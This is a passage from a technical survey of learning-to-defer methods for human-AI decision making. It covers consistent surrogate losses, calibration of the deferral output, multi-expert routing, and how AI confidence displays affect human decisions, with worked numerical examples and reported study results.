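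You et al. then fine-tuned three of the models to ask at better times, while keeping their answers close to the originals. This cut the average loss from bad asking decisions by 59–87%. In a separate task with a larger model as the expert, they left both models' answers unchanged and used a simple external rule to ask whenever the expert's expected score, after costs, was higher than the model's. The rule gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question over the models' own choices. Using a single accuracy figure for each model worked as well as using its confidence on each question. These experiments show that a developer can gain a lot by improving when a model asks, before changing how it answers. They involved no human experts, and they did not train answering and asking jointly, so they don't show whether joint training would add anything.

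Joint training also needs examples with expert answers, which can be expensive. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports that a deferral rule that needs no training was about as accurate as trained deferral systems while using up to 91.3% fewer of these examples.

Value of information can also be used to train a language model that advises a person. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the language model Qwen3-8B to find facts in a text that an existing recommendation did not reflect. The reward depends on how much better the best possible decision becomes when those facts are added to the recommendation. The model gets no reward for facts that the text doesn't support, and it gets the full reward for outputting nothing when there is nothing useful to add.

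In a study, 232 participants judged whether conversations were toxic. Their accuracy was 60.9% with these facts and 49.8% with the recommendation alone. With direct predictions from a model fine-tuned to predict the right answer, accuracy was 48.2%, even though those predictions contained the most useful information in theory. The difference between facts and predictions may be due to the form of the advice as well as the training objective. Facts chosen to predict the answer without regard to the existing recommendation are a closer comparison, and accuracy with them was 48.0%.

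## Surrogate losses for deciding between model and expert

Wilder and colleagues' joint training does not guarantee that the finished system makes the best use of the expert. Other researchers have looked for losses that provide this guarantee for systems that either answer a case themselves or pass it to the expert and adopt the expert's answer.

The quantity they want to minimise is the deferral loss. Let $m(x)$ be the model's answer to case $x$, $h$ the expert's answer and $c$ the fee for the expert's time. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers by itself. Then

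$$L=(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[m(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[h\neq y]+c\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With a fee of 0.1, a right answer from the model costs nothing, a right answer from the expert costs 0.1, and a wrong one from the expert costs 1.1.

Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that answer $k$ is right, given the model's input, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right. The best rule is to defer when $e(x)-c$ is larger than the largest $\eta_k(x)$. But gradient descent can't find this rule by minimising $L$ directly. The loss changes only when the model's answer changes or the case moves between the model and the expert, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, as with team utility.

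### "Defer" as one more answer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as an extra class. A network for $K$ possible answers gets one more output, and the usual softmax function turns all $K+1$ scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and $p_\perp$ that sum to 1. The system defers when $p_\perp$ is the largest. The training loss, leaving out the fee, is

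$$\ell=-\ln p_y-\mathbb{1}[h=y]\,\ln p_\perp$$

If the expert was wrong on a training case, the loss is ordinary log-loss. If the expert was right, the true answer and "defer" are both acceptable outputs, and the loss includes a log term for each.

To see what this loss rewards, average it over many cases that look the same to the model:

$$-\sum_k \eta_k\ln p_k-e\ln p_\perp$$

The weights $\eta_k$ sum to 1, so all the weights together sum to $1+e$. Dividing by that total turns them into probabilities and the expression into an ordinary expected log-loss. Since log-loss is a proper scoring rule, the minimum is where the outputs equal those probabilities:

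$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+e},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{e}{1+e}$$

Suppose the two possible answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The best outputs are $0.7/1.8=0.389$ and $0.3/1.8=0.167$ for the two answers, and $0.8/1.8=0.444$ for "defer". Since "defer" has the largest output, the system correctly hands the case to the expert. If the expert were right with probability 0.6, the outputs would be 0.438, 0.188 and 0.375, and the system would answer by itself.

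A more general version of the loss can include a fee for consulting the expert. It weights the logarithm of each output by the highest cost of any option on that case minus the cost of the option that output represents. With a fee of 0.15 for the expert who is right 80% of the time, the optimal outputs become 0.42, 0.19 and 0.39. The system now answers the case itself, because the expected cost is 0.30 for answering and 0.35 for deferring.

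The division by $1+e$ shrinks all the outputs equally, so it never changes which one is largest. This is why Mozannar and Sontag can prove that the loss is consistent, meaning that driving it to its minimum also gives the best decisions on the deferral loss. In symbols, for any sequence of trained systems $g_1,g_2,\dots$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(g_n)]\to\inf_g\mathbb{E}[\ell(g)]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}[L(g_n)]\to\inf_g\mathbb{E}[L(g)]$$

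where both minima are over all possible functions. A developer can therefore pursue a joint objective with a slightly modified log-loss and keep the smoothness and convexity that make log-loss convenient.

### What the modified loss leaves unchanged

The loss can also be split into two parts. Let $q_y=p_y/(1-p_\perp)$ be the probability that the model gives the true answer once "defer" is set aside. Then

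$$\ell=-\ln q_y\;-\;\ln(1-p_\perp)-\mathbb{1}[h=y]\ln p_\perp$$

The first part is ordinary log-loss on the model's own answer, applied at full strength to every case, including those the system will defer. The rest concerns only the defer output, so the expert's record can influence the model's answers only through parameters the outputs share. By contrast, the blended loss of Wilder and colleagues nearly stops correcting the model on cases where the system is likely to ask the person and the person is right.

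To make the model specialise, Mozannar and Sontag multiply $-\ln p_y$ by a number $\alpha$ whenever the expert was right, so a value below 1 gives those cases less weight. In 200 simulated problems with linear models and 1,000 training cases each, setting $\alpha=0$ improved the system's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over training the model and an estimate of the expert's accuracy separately and then comparing their confidence. Setting $\alpha=1$ gave no improvement, as the split above would suggest.

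However, the loss is consistent only when $\alpha=1$. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time, the expert is right 60% of the time, and the expert's errors don't depend on which answer is true. With $\alpha=0$, the weights become $0.4\times0.7=0.28$ and $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ for the two answers and 0.6 for deferring, so the system defers to the expert even though the model is more accurate. The setting that helped the low-capacity models in this simulation lacks the consistency guarantee.

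With larger networks, the benefit came mostly from using data more efficiently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Their method was about one percentage point more accurate on average than separate training. When they trained on only 2,000 images, with an expert who knew five classes, their method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. They attribute this to training one network instead of two.

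### The defer output is not the expert's accuracy

A hospital might want to know how likely the expert is to be right, for example to decide whether a deferred case needs a second opinion. In the worked case the defer output was 0.444, though the expert was right 80% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the expert's accuracy has to be recovered by inverting the formula:

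$$\hat e=\frac{p_\perp}{1-p_\perp}$$

This gives $0.444/0.556=0.8$ at the optimum. But a trained network is never exactly at the optimum, and the softmax does not keep $p_\perp$ below one half. If $p_\perp$ were 0.6, the estimated probability that the expert is right would be $0.6/0.4=1.5$.

Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on half the classes and much less often on the others. The estimated accuracy of the expert exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these values down to 1 left an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between estimated and actual accuracy. The decisions can still be right, because consistency depends only on which output is largest.

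Their alternative makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible answer and another for whether the expert is right. Each prediction has its own log-loss, and the defer output now estimates $e$ directly. This loss is also consistent, and it cut the gap to 3.01 points without reducing accuracy. However, the probabilities of the possible answers no longer have to sum to 1.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proves that any symmetric loss, meaning one that treats "defer" exactly like another answer, produces an estimate of the expert's accuracy with no upper limit, whether or not it uses a softmax. The paper attributes the problem to this symmetry, whereas Verma and Nalisnick blamed the softmax. The answer probabilities must sum to 1, but the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless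 of them, and a symmetric loss ignores this difference.

They keep the softmax for the $K$ answers and compute the expert's accuracy separately. If $s_k$ are the scores for the answers and $s_\perp$ the score for deferring, the estimate is

$$\hat e=\frac{e^{s_\perp}}{e^{s_\perp}+\sum_k e^{s_k}-\max_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $e^{(\cdot)}$ is the exponential function. Suppose the exponentials of the two answer scores are 7 and 3, so that the answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Subtracting the larger leaves 3. An exponential of 12 for deferring then gives $12/(12+3)=0.8$, and an exponential of 7 gives exactly 0.7. The estimated accuracy therefore passes the model's top probability at the same point where the defer score passes the top answer score. Training applies log-loss to the answer and a second log-loss to whether the expert was right.

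The table shows part of their results. On CIFAR-100, the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the others. On ImageNet-16H, the expert's answers came from data on real people. The last column gives the error if the expert has time for only 10% of cases.

| Data and loss | Error | Cases the model answers | Gap in estimated expert accuracy | Error with a 10% limit |
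|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Mozannar and Sontag | 24.1% | 60% | 18.7 | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Verma and Nalisnick | 22.8% | 80% | 6.1 | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Cao and colleagues | 22.5% | 93% | 5.6 | 22.5% |
| ImageNet-16H, Mozannar and Sontag | 15.1% | 26% | 22.9 | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-16H, Verma and Nalisnick | 14.2% | 22% | 11.6 | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-16H, Cao and colleagues | 12.6% | 39% | 8.1 | 57.8% |

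The differences in error are modest, but systems trained with the older losses deferred far more often than necessary and did much worse when the expert's time was limited. None of these CIFAR-100 systems clearly beat a model working alone. Mozannar and Sontag had reported 79.3% accuracy (20.7% error) for a network of the same type trained without an expert. The comparison is rough because training details may differ, but a consistent loss evidently doesn't ensure that adding an expert helps.

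Cao and colleagues also quantify consistency. If their loss is within $\delta$ of its minimum, the deferral error and the error of the model answering alone are each within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of the best possible. The bound is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees only that either error rate is at most 20 percentage points above its optimum.

### When the model cannot represent the best rule

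Consistency is defined relative to the best of all possible functions. A developer who trains a linear model chooses from a much smaller set, and minimizing a consistent loss may not find the best function in that set.

In a constructed example, 60% of a clinic's scans are of adults and 40% are of children. The expert is always right about adults and is right about 40% of the children. The model can read only one of two features. The adult feature determines the answer for every adult but is uninformative about children, and the child feature does the reverse. Both possible answers are equally common, and the system can always tell adults from children when deciding whether to defer. The system would make no errors if the model read the child feature and it deferred all adults to the expert.

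| | Reads the child feature | Reads the adult feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log-loss of the model | 0.416 | 0.277 |
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 1.583 | 1.444 |
| Best achievable deferral error | 0% | 20% |

Mozannar and Sontag's loss favours the adult feature by 0.139, the same margin as ordinary log-loss. The model learns to predict the adult cases, which the expert would have got right anyway, and its predictions for the children are guesses. Setting $\alpha=0$ would select the child feature here, with a loss of 0.269 against 0.436 for the adult feature.

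Mozannar and Sontag had already defined the missing property, realizable consistency. A loss has this property for a set of models if, whenever some model and deferral rule in the set make no errors, getting close enough to the lowest loss within the set brings the error close to zero. "Realizable" means that such an error-free pair exists. They also showed that an extension of an earlier loss by Madras and colleagues, which averages the model's loss and the expert's, is realizable-consistent for linear models and neural networks but not consistent in the ordinary sense, over all functions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a system trained with this loss never deferred.

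In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a synthetic problem in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule together make no errors. The expert is perfect on one side of a line, and a second line separates the two classes on the other side. None of the earlier losses or confidence-based methods they tested found a good pair of classifier and deferral rule.

They then proved that no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can always find a linear pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, even when an error-free pair exists. The result assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most researchers believe. Without deferral, linear programming can easily find an error-free linear classifier when one exists.

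The proof uses a problem already known to be hard, in which a case is positive only if it lies on the right side of both of two unknown lines. If the expert always answers "negative", a system can defer every case on the wrong side of one line and use the other line to classify the rest. Anyone who could quickly find a good deferral system could therefore also find the two lines. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean every real dataset is hard.

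For problems of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues find the best linear pair exactly. For each training case $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong, and $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers. The system's error on the case is

$$\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)+r_i\,\mathbb{1}[h_i\neq y_i]$$

The first term counts a model error only if the system keeps the case. Writing it this way avoids multiplying two unknowns, so standard mixed-integer linear programming software can search for the minimum. A dataset of 1,000 cases needs 2,000 yes-or-no variables. The method minimises the training error whether or not an error-free pair exists, though it assumes no case lies exactly on a boundary.

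The developer can also add constraints, such as a limit on how often the system defers or a requirement that error rates be equal across groups. The deferral loss alone doesn't ensure equal error rates. In Mozannar and Sontag's simulation of hate-speech moderation, harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged more often than other harmless tweets. The difference in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.449 for the system that combined them by comparing their confidence.

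For larger problems, Mozannar and colleagues propose a differentiable loss that is realizable-consistent for linear pairs, and they report that it is competitive with earlier losses for nonlinear models. The consistency guarantee applies to systems that come close to the loss's minimum, but the hardness result means that no efficient training method can always come that close.

### Bounds for a limited set of models

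Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether their new loss was also consistent over all functions. They left open the problem of finding a loss with both properties, according to Mao (2025) in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mao, Mohri and Zhong have since found such losses, first for one expert and then for several.

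Their work also supplies bounds for a given set of models $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear ones. These have the form

$$\Delta_L+U_L\;\le\;\Gamma\big(\Delta_\ell+U_\ell\big)$$

Here $\Delta_L$ is how far the system's deferral loss is above the lowest achievable within $\mathcal{H}$, and $\Delta_\ell$ is the same for the surrogate. $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function. The two $U$ terms, called minimizability gaps, measure how much the lowest achievable loss would fall if the developer could choose a different member of $\mathcal{H}$ for each case.

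In the example of adults and children, reading the adult feature gives the lowest surrogate loss, so $\Delta_\ell=0$. But choosing the better feature separately for each patient would lower the loss from 1.444 to 1.167, so $U_\ell=0.277$. The bound therefore allows some excess error even after perfect training, and the system's error rate is 20 percentage points higher than necessary. If the model had enough capacity to read both features, the gap would be zero. The bounds thus give the strongest guarantees for high-capacity models, where this protection is least necessary. Realizable consistency rules out the mistake in the example.

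One of the losses by Mao and colleagues does avoid it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* gives the formula, which for a single expert is

$$1-\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[h=y]\,p_\perp\big)$$

The lowest value of this loss is 0 with the child feature and 0.20 with the adult feature, the same as the deferral errors. However, the loss has no logarithm. Without the deferral term, it is the absolute error, $1-p_y$, so like expected team utility, it rewards overconfidence and hardly corrects confident mistakes. The loss encourages the model to specialise, but a developer who uses it gives up the calibrated probabilities and strong gradients that log-loss provides.

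Mao also analyses two-stage training, which first trains the model and then fits a deferral rule to it. The new losses for the second stage have bounds of the same type and are realizable-consistent when the cost of deferring is constant. But because the model is already finished at that stage, it cannot adapt to the experts.

### Several experts

The obvious way to extend Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several experts, such as the doctors in a hospital, is to add a defer output for each expert and a log term for each expert who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* (April 2026) shows that this extension works worse as the number of experts grows.

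If the earlier case with answer probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 has ten experts who always agree and are right 80% of the time, the weights sum to $1+10\times0.8=9$. The model's top answer gets an output of $0.7/9=0.078$ and each expert gets $0.8/9=0.089$. The decision to defer is still right, but the margin has shrunk from 0.056 to 0.011, so a small error in training can reverse the decision.

Cases on which many experts are right also dominate training, though they tend to be easy cases where the choice between model and expert matters least. If six of eight experts are right, the multiplier on the gradient is seven times that of ordinary cross-entropy. A loss called PiCCE avoids this by rewarding only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. But it pushes down the scores of the other correct experts, so an expert who scores highest early in training can stay highest permanently,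 and the system may never learn to use a rare specialist.

The paper's own solution stops treating experts as extra classes. One softmax estimates the answer probabilities $p$, and a separate yes-or-no output $u_j$ estimates how likely each of the $J$ experts is to be right. The loss is

$$-\ln p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\mathbb{1}[h_j=y]\ln u_j+\mathbb{1}[h_j\neq y]\ln(1-u_j)\Big]$$

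where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the expert terms. The system defers to the expert with the highest $u_j$ if that exceeds the largest answer probability. The constant in the paper's error guarantee doesn't grow with the number of experts, as long as the weight on each one, $\lambda/J$, stays the same. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, it was the only method compared that remained stable as experts were added and kept using rare specialists. It also improved on a stand-alone classifier on every real dataset.

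The new loss consists entirely of log-loss, applied both to predicting the answer and to predicting who will get it right. In the example of adults and children, a model trained with it would still select the adult feature, because the term for the model's answers is ordinary log-loss. The method amounts to estimating everything separately within one network and then comparing the estimates, which is close to the confidence-based method that Mozannar and Sontag set out to improve on. This is a sensible design for a network large enough to learn every case, but with a small model it gives up the benefit of adapting to the expert.

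### Experts who receive advice or change over time

Sometimes the system must also decide what information to get for the expert, such as a further test or a document search. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, show that a natural approach, multiplying a smooth loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the advice, can choose the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, because the advice is expensive, while a second expert costs 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, however, this approach scores each expert by twice the square root of the expert's cost without advice times the cost with it. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system chooses the second, which has the lower score,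 because the first would be costly with advice that the system should not get anyway.

Treating every pairing of expert and advice as a separate class restores consistency, but the estimates become noisy when the training records lack some of the advice. If half the records include a test result, those records count double and the others count as zero. The estimate then varies with how many records happened to include the test, even if the expert's error with the test is always the same.

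Montreuil and colleagues instead use one expert without advice as a reference, since every record shows whether that expert was right. Suppose an option is wrong 10% of the time when the reference expert is right and 60% of the time when the reference is wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20% of cases. The option's error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. Training estimates all three probabilities with log-loss, and records without the paid advice still help estimate how often the reference is wrong. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER and a second dataset, Sensitive, the method had the lowest average loss at every advice fee tested when the training records included all the advice. Training on records with only some of the advice did even better at most budgets when both versions paid for the same number of pieces of advice. The researchers measured these losses on the same development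 data they used to choose the reference expert, so the losses may be somewhat lower than they would be on new data.

Experts also go off shift, get tired or leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while in use, with a changing pool of experts. After each case, the system finds out only whether the option it chose was right, so it sometimes picks an option at random to learn about the others. Over $T$ cases, its total excess loss compared with the best fixed linear rule grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on the average excess per case halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. Under a further condition on the scores, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$, and four times as many cases are enough to halve the bound on the average.

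In experiments on synthetic and real data, the system routed cases selectively as experts' availability and reliability changed. But the proof assumes that the surrogate's minimizability gap is zero. This assumption can fail for linear models, as in the example with two features. Choosing at random may also be unacceptable in medicine, since the options include the model's possible answers as well as the experts.

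In October 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the theory to systems in which every option is a model still in training. A router either picks one of several classifiers directly or tries them in sequence, starting with those that need the least computation. They replace log-loss with a hinge loss, weighted by the probability that the router chooses each classifier, so that each one's training focuses on the cases it is likely to receive. For a router that picks among $T$ classifiers with $K$ possible answers, they prove that the excess error is at most $T(K-1)$ times the excess surrogate loss. With two classifiers and two answers, an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of at most 0.02. A square-root bound like that of Cao and colleagues would allow 0.14, although the two losses are not on the same scale.

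The hinge loss doesn't produce probabilities, which matters less when no person would read them. Liu and colleagues also use unlabelled data to correct the router after training, which they report can fix routing errors when labelled data is scarce. In their experiments with language models, they route questions between models of different sizes and don't involve human experts.

### Expert answers and control of the decision

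The standard losses need two labels for every training case, the right answer and the expert's answer. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the right answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's answer from a radiologist who wasn't part of it. The expense of collecting these labels is one reason they concentrate on linear models, which need less data.

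A developer can reduce the cost by collecting expert answers for only some cases and predicting whether the expert would be right on the rest, since the loss depends only on whether the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag tried this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images that had human annotations and 50,000 that did not. They simulated an average annotator with 95.2% accuracy. A model trained on the annotated images predicted whether the annotator would be right on the others, and the resulting system reached 96.3% accuracy. Comparing separately trained confidence estimates gave 95.1%, no better than always asking the annotator.

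All these losses also assume that the system decides who answers. Mozannar and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that people who receive an AI's answer as a second opinion rely on it too much when it is wrong. Under deferral, the expert can work without seeing the model's answer, and the training data record how experts perform without it.

Suppose a hospital starts showing doctors the model's answer on deferred cases. If misleading suggestions cut a doctor's accuracy from 80% to 65%, a model that is right 70% of the time should keep the case, but a system trained on the doctor's unaided answers would still defer it. If the doctor can also overrule the model on the cases it keeps, $r(x)$ no longer determines whose answer counts, so minimising the deferral loss no longer guarantees the best final decisions.

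## Choosing the confidence or the options shown to a person

When a person makes the final decision and the developer can't retrain the model, the developer can still change what the person sees. One option is to restate the model's confidence in a form people use better. Another is to replace the single recommendation with a short list of answers.

### Fitting the stated confidence to the person

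*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) started from data on how people respond to advice. Participants first answered a question with two possible answers by placing a pointer on a scale. Each end meant certainty in one answer, and the middle meant no idea. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer.

The researchers fitted a human model, made of two small neural networks, to 7,871 such answers from 246 people. The first network predicts whether a person will change their response, which people did about half the time. The second predicts how far the person will move the pointer if they do.

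They then looked for a better way to display the advice. If the advice has confidence $c$, the person sees $c'$ instead, where

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=e^{\beta}\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

and neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ can be negative. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ nothing changes. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, 60% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92%, and even advice at 50% appears as 73%. The recommended answer stays the same throughout.

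To choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they minimised

$$\sum_i\Big[(1-a_i)\,\ell(r_i,y_i)+a_i\,\ell(r_i',y_i)\Big]$$

Here $r_i$ is the person's first response to question $i$, $a_i$ is the predicted chance that they change it, $r_i'$ is the predicted new response, and $\ell$ is log-loss. The method keeps log-loss but applies it to the person's final answer. Both networks are smooth, so gradient descent works and the objective no longer has the abrupt accept threshold that made team utility hard to optimise.

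Choosing the displayed confidence to minimise log-loss on the person's final answer also limits how far it can exaggerate. Take a simplified person, of the kind Vodrahalli and colleagues analyse, who adopts advice at its stated confidence, but only if that is more than ten points above their own. If this person is 65% confident and right 65% of the time, their average log-loss is 0.647. When the advice is right 70% of the time, showing 70% has no effect, but showing just over 75% makes the person adopt it and lowers the loss to 0.617. When the advice is right only 66% of the time, showing just over 75% raises the loss to 0.661, so it is better to show 66%.

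### Better information or a push to rely on the advice?

The researchers tested the fitted display on four tasks of 32 questions each. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone in census data had a high income. The advice was the average of answers from an earlier group of people, not the output of an AI, so its confidence was roughly calibrated.

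They recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the modified confidence. The modified version improved people's accuracy and their confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. They then tried the same modification on 50 British participants for each of two tasks, art and cities. Accuracy was higher with the modified confidence than with the original, by 8.5 percentage points on art and 1.7 points on cities. With the American and British data combined, the effect on accuracy had a p-value of about 0.009.

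So the modified display probably helped the participants. It is less clear that it helped by conveying confidence better, because the advice was more accurate than they were on every task.

| Task | People alone | Advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 26.4 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 16.8 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 5.4 points |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 8.0 points |

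When a question has only two possible answers and the person and the advice disagree, one of them must be right. The advice was right more often in those cases, so a person who switched to it more often would usually become more accurate, whatever made them switch. The improvements were indeed larger on the art and cities tasks, where the advice was most accurate relative to people, and the British replication used only those two tasks.

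A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix tests this more directly. The researchers divided 100 people doing the art task into four groups. One group saw the original confidence and one saw the fitted version. The other two saw the same confidence on every recommendation, moderate for one group and high for the other, so it couldn't help them tell which advice to trust. After adjusting for people's first responses, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original confidence, 28.5 with the fitted version, 26.5 with constant moderate confidence and 29.1 with constant high confidence.

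Vodrahalli and colleagues still prefer the fitted version, because people responded to it more often. With about 25 people per group, the differences among the three modified displays mean little. But if a constant high confidence works as well as a fitted curve, the simplest explanation is that people were ignoring good advice, and anything that got them to follow it more often helped. Even with the fitted version, people were 82.7% accurate, when they would have been about 90% accurate if they had copied every recommendation.

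The formula also could not have produced the right display for a person and a model that are more evenly matched. If people do better than the model's weak advice but worse than its strong advice, the display should make the weak advice look weaker and the strong advice look stronger. That requires a negative $\beta$, which the method doesn't allow. We don't know whether the method would help a doctor who is more accurate than the model on some cases.

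The researchers warn against using the method in practice. They agree that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user", and say they aimed to show why developers should model people's behaviour. Their participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the confidence was inflated. A doctor who uses a model for months could discover this and might then discount all the model's advice, even when high confidence was justified.

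### Why honest confidence can still mislead

The alternative is to keep the confidence honest. Calibration is not enough for this if the person knows something the model doesn't.

In a constructed example, a model estimates the chance that a treatment will help a patient. It gives 60% for half the patients and 80% for the rest, and both figures are correct on average. The 80% estimates depend heavily on one blood test. The doctor sometimes notices that a sample was mishandled, and the mishandling isn't in the record.

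| Model's confidence | What the doctor noticed | Share of patients | True chance that treatment helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | mishandled sample | 25% | 55% |
| 60% | nothing wrong | 25% | 65% |
| 80% | mishandled sample | 15% | 45% |
| 80% | nothing wrong | 35% | 95% |

Suppose unnecessary treatment and missed treatment are equally bad, so the doctor should treat whenever the chance that treatment is needed is above 50%. When the sample was mishandled, the doctor should follow the model's advice at 60% and reject it at 80%. This would make 71.5% of all decisions right.

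A sensible doctor is unlikely to find this rule. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* defines a rational person as one who, other things equal, never trusts a prediction less because its confidence is higher. So a rational doctor who treats at 60% confidence must also treat at 80%. The best remaining rule is to treat everyone, which is right 70% of the time. The model could achieve that alone, so the doctor's extra knowledge doesn't improve the decisions.

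More training on the same records would not help, because 60% and 80% are already the exact probabilities given the record, and those minimize log-loss. The paper's proof that calibrated confidence is not always enough for a rational person to decide well also applies to this model.

### Human-aligned calibration

The paper's solution is a property called human-alignment. Let $h$ be the person's confidence in a positive outcome before seeing the advice, and $b$ the model's. Perfect alignment means that

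$$P(Y=1\mid h,b)\;\le\;P(Y=1\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

In other words, if the person and the model are both at least as confident in one case as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in that case. Under this condition, some rule that a rational person could follow is as good as any other rule. If the condition fails by at most $\alpha$, the best rule a rational person could follow loses at most a fixed multiple of $\alpha$ compared with the best possible rule. That multiple is 2.5 when a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In the example, the outcome becomes 10 percentage points less likely where the condition requires it to be at least as likely, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 25 points, but the actual loss is 1.5 points.

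A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the doctor would first report their confidence to the system. A doctor who had noticed a mishandled sample would then see 55% instead of 60%, or 45% instead of 80%. With these figures, doctors would make the best decisions by treating whenever the displayed figure is above 50%.

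However, the displayed figure already takes the doctor's doubts into account, so it is no longer an independent second opinion. A doctor who sees 55% and lowers it again because of the mishandled sample will wrongly withhold treatment. The figure is much like the probability that Wilder and colleagues estimate after asking a person. A developer can train a model to estimate that probability with ordinary log-loss, by adding the person's opinion to the model's inputs. The system could then apply the 50% threshold itself, so the final human decision is useful mainly if the person knows something that their stated confidence leaves out.

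### Does alignment improve decisions?

The 2023 paper tested the theory on 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans, from the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People raised their own confidence as the AI's confidence rose, as the definition of rationality assumes. The cities task, which had the smallest violations of alignment, was the only one where they outperformed the AI alone.

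This fits the theory, but four tasks are too few to establish a relationship, and the other three don't fit it well. On the census task, which had the worst alignment, people with advice almost matched the AI on the paper's measure of ranking accuracy (79.9% against 80.0%). On art, where the average alignment violation was about a twentieth as large, they scored 4.7 points below the AI. The paper recommends treating its conclusions with caution until someone varies alignment within a single task.

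Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, did this with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Each confidence level covered two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the confidence implied and one with fewer by the same number, so the AI was calibrated by design.

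The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's confidence implied, and too many when it had less. For a given AI confidence, people therefore tended to be less sure of red when red was more likely. A second group saw cards biased the other way, and a third saw an unbiased sample. Each group had about 100 people.

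People whose first guess was not the better bet were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the better bet in the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group. This large effect may not come from the mechanism in the theorem. The researchers calculated that the best accuracy a rational rule could achieve was nearly the same in every group. The cards shown to the poorly aligned group also pulled people's guesses towards the AI's view, so people disagreed with the AI less often and it had fewer chances to correct a mistake.

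A better test of the remedy comes from a fourth group, who saw the same biased cards as the poorly aligned group. For this group, the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence using multicalibration, with data from 302 other participants. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people chose the better bet about 2 percentage points more often, whether or not their first guess had been right. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong. The remedy's benefit in this game was small, so the much larger difference between the other groups is not a good guide to what a developer would gain from it.

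Alignment may also help people learn to use a model more easily. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers someone who finds out the right answer after each decision. Suppose the person has four levels of confidence and the AI has 100. Without alignment, the person may have to learn separately what to do for each of the 400 combinations, whereas perfect alignment reduces this to four thresholds on the AI's confidence, one for each level of the person's own.

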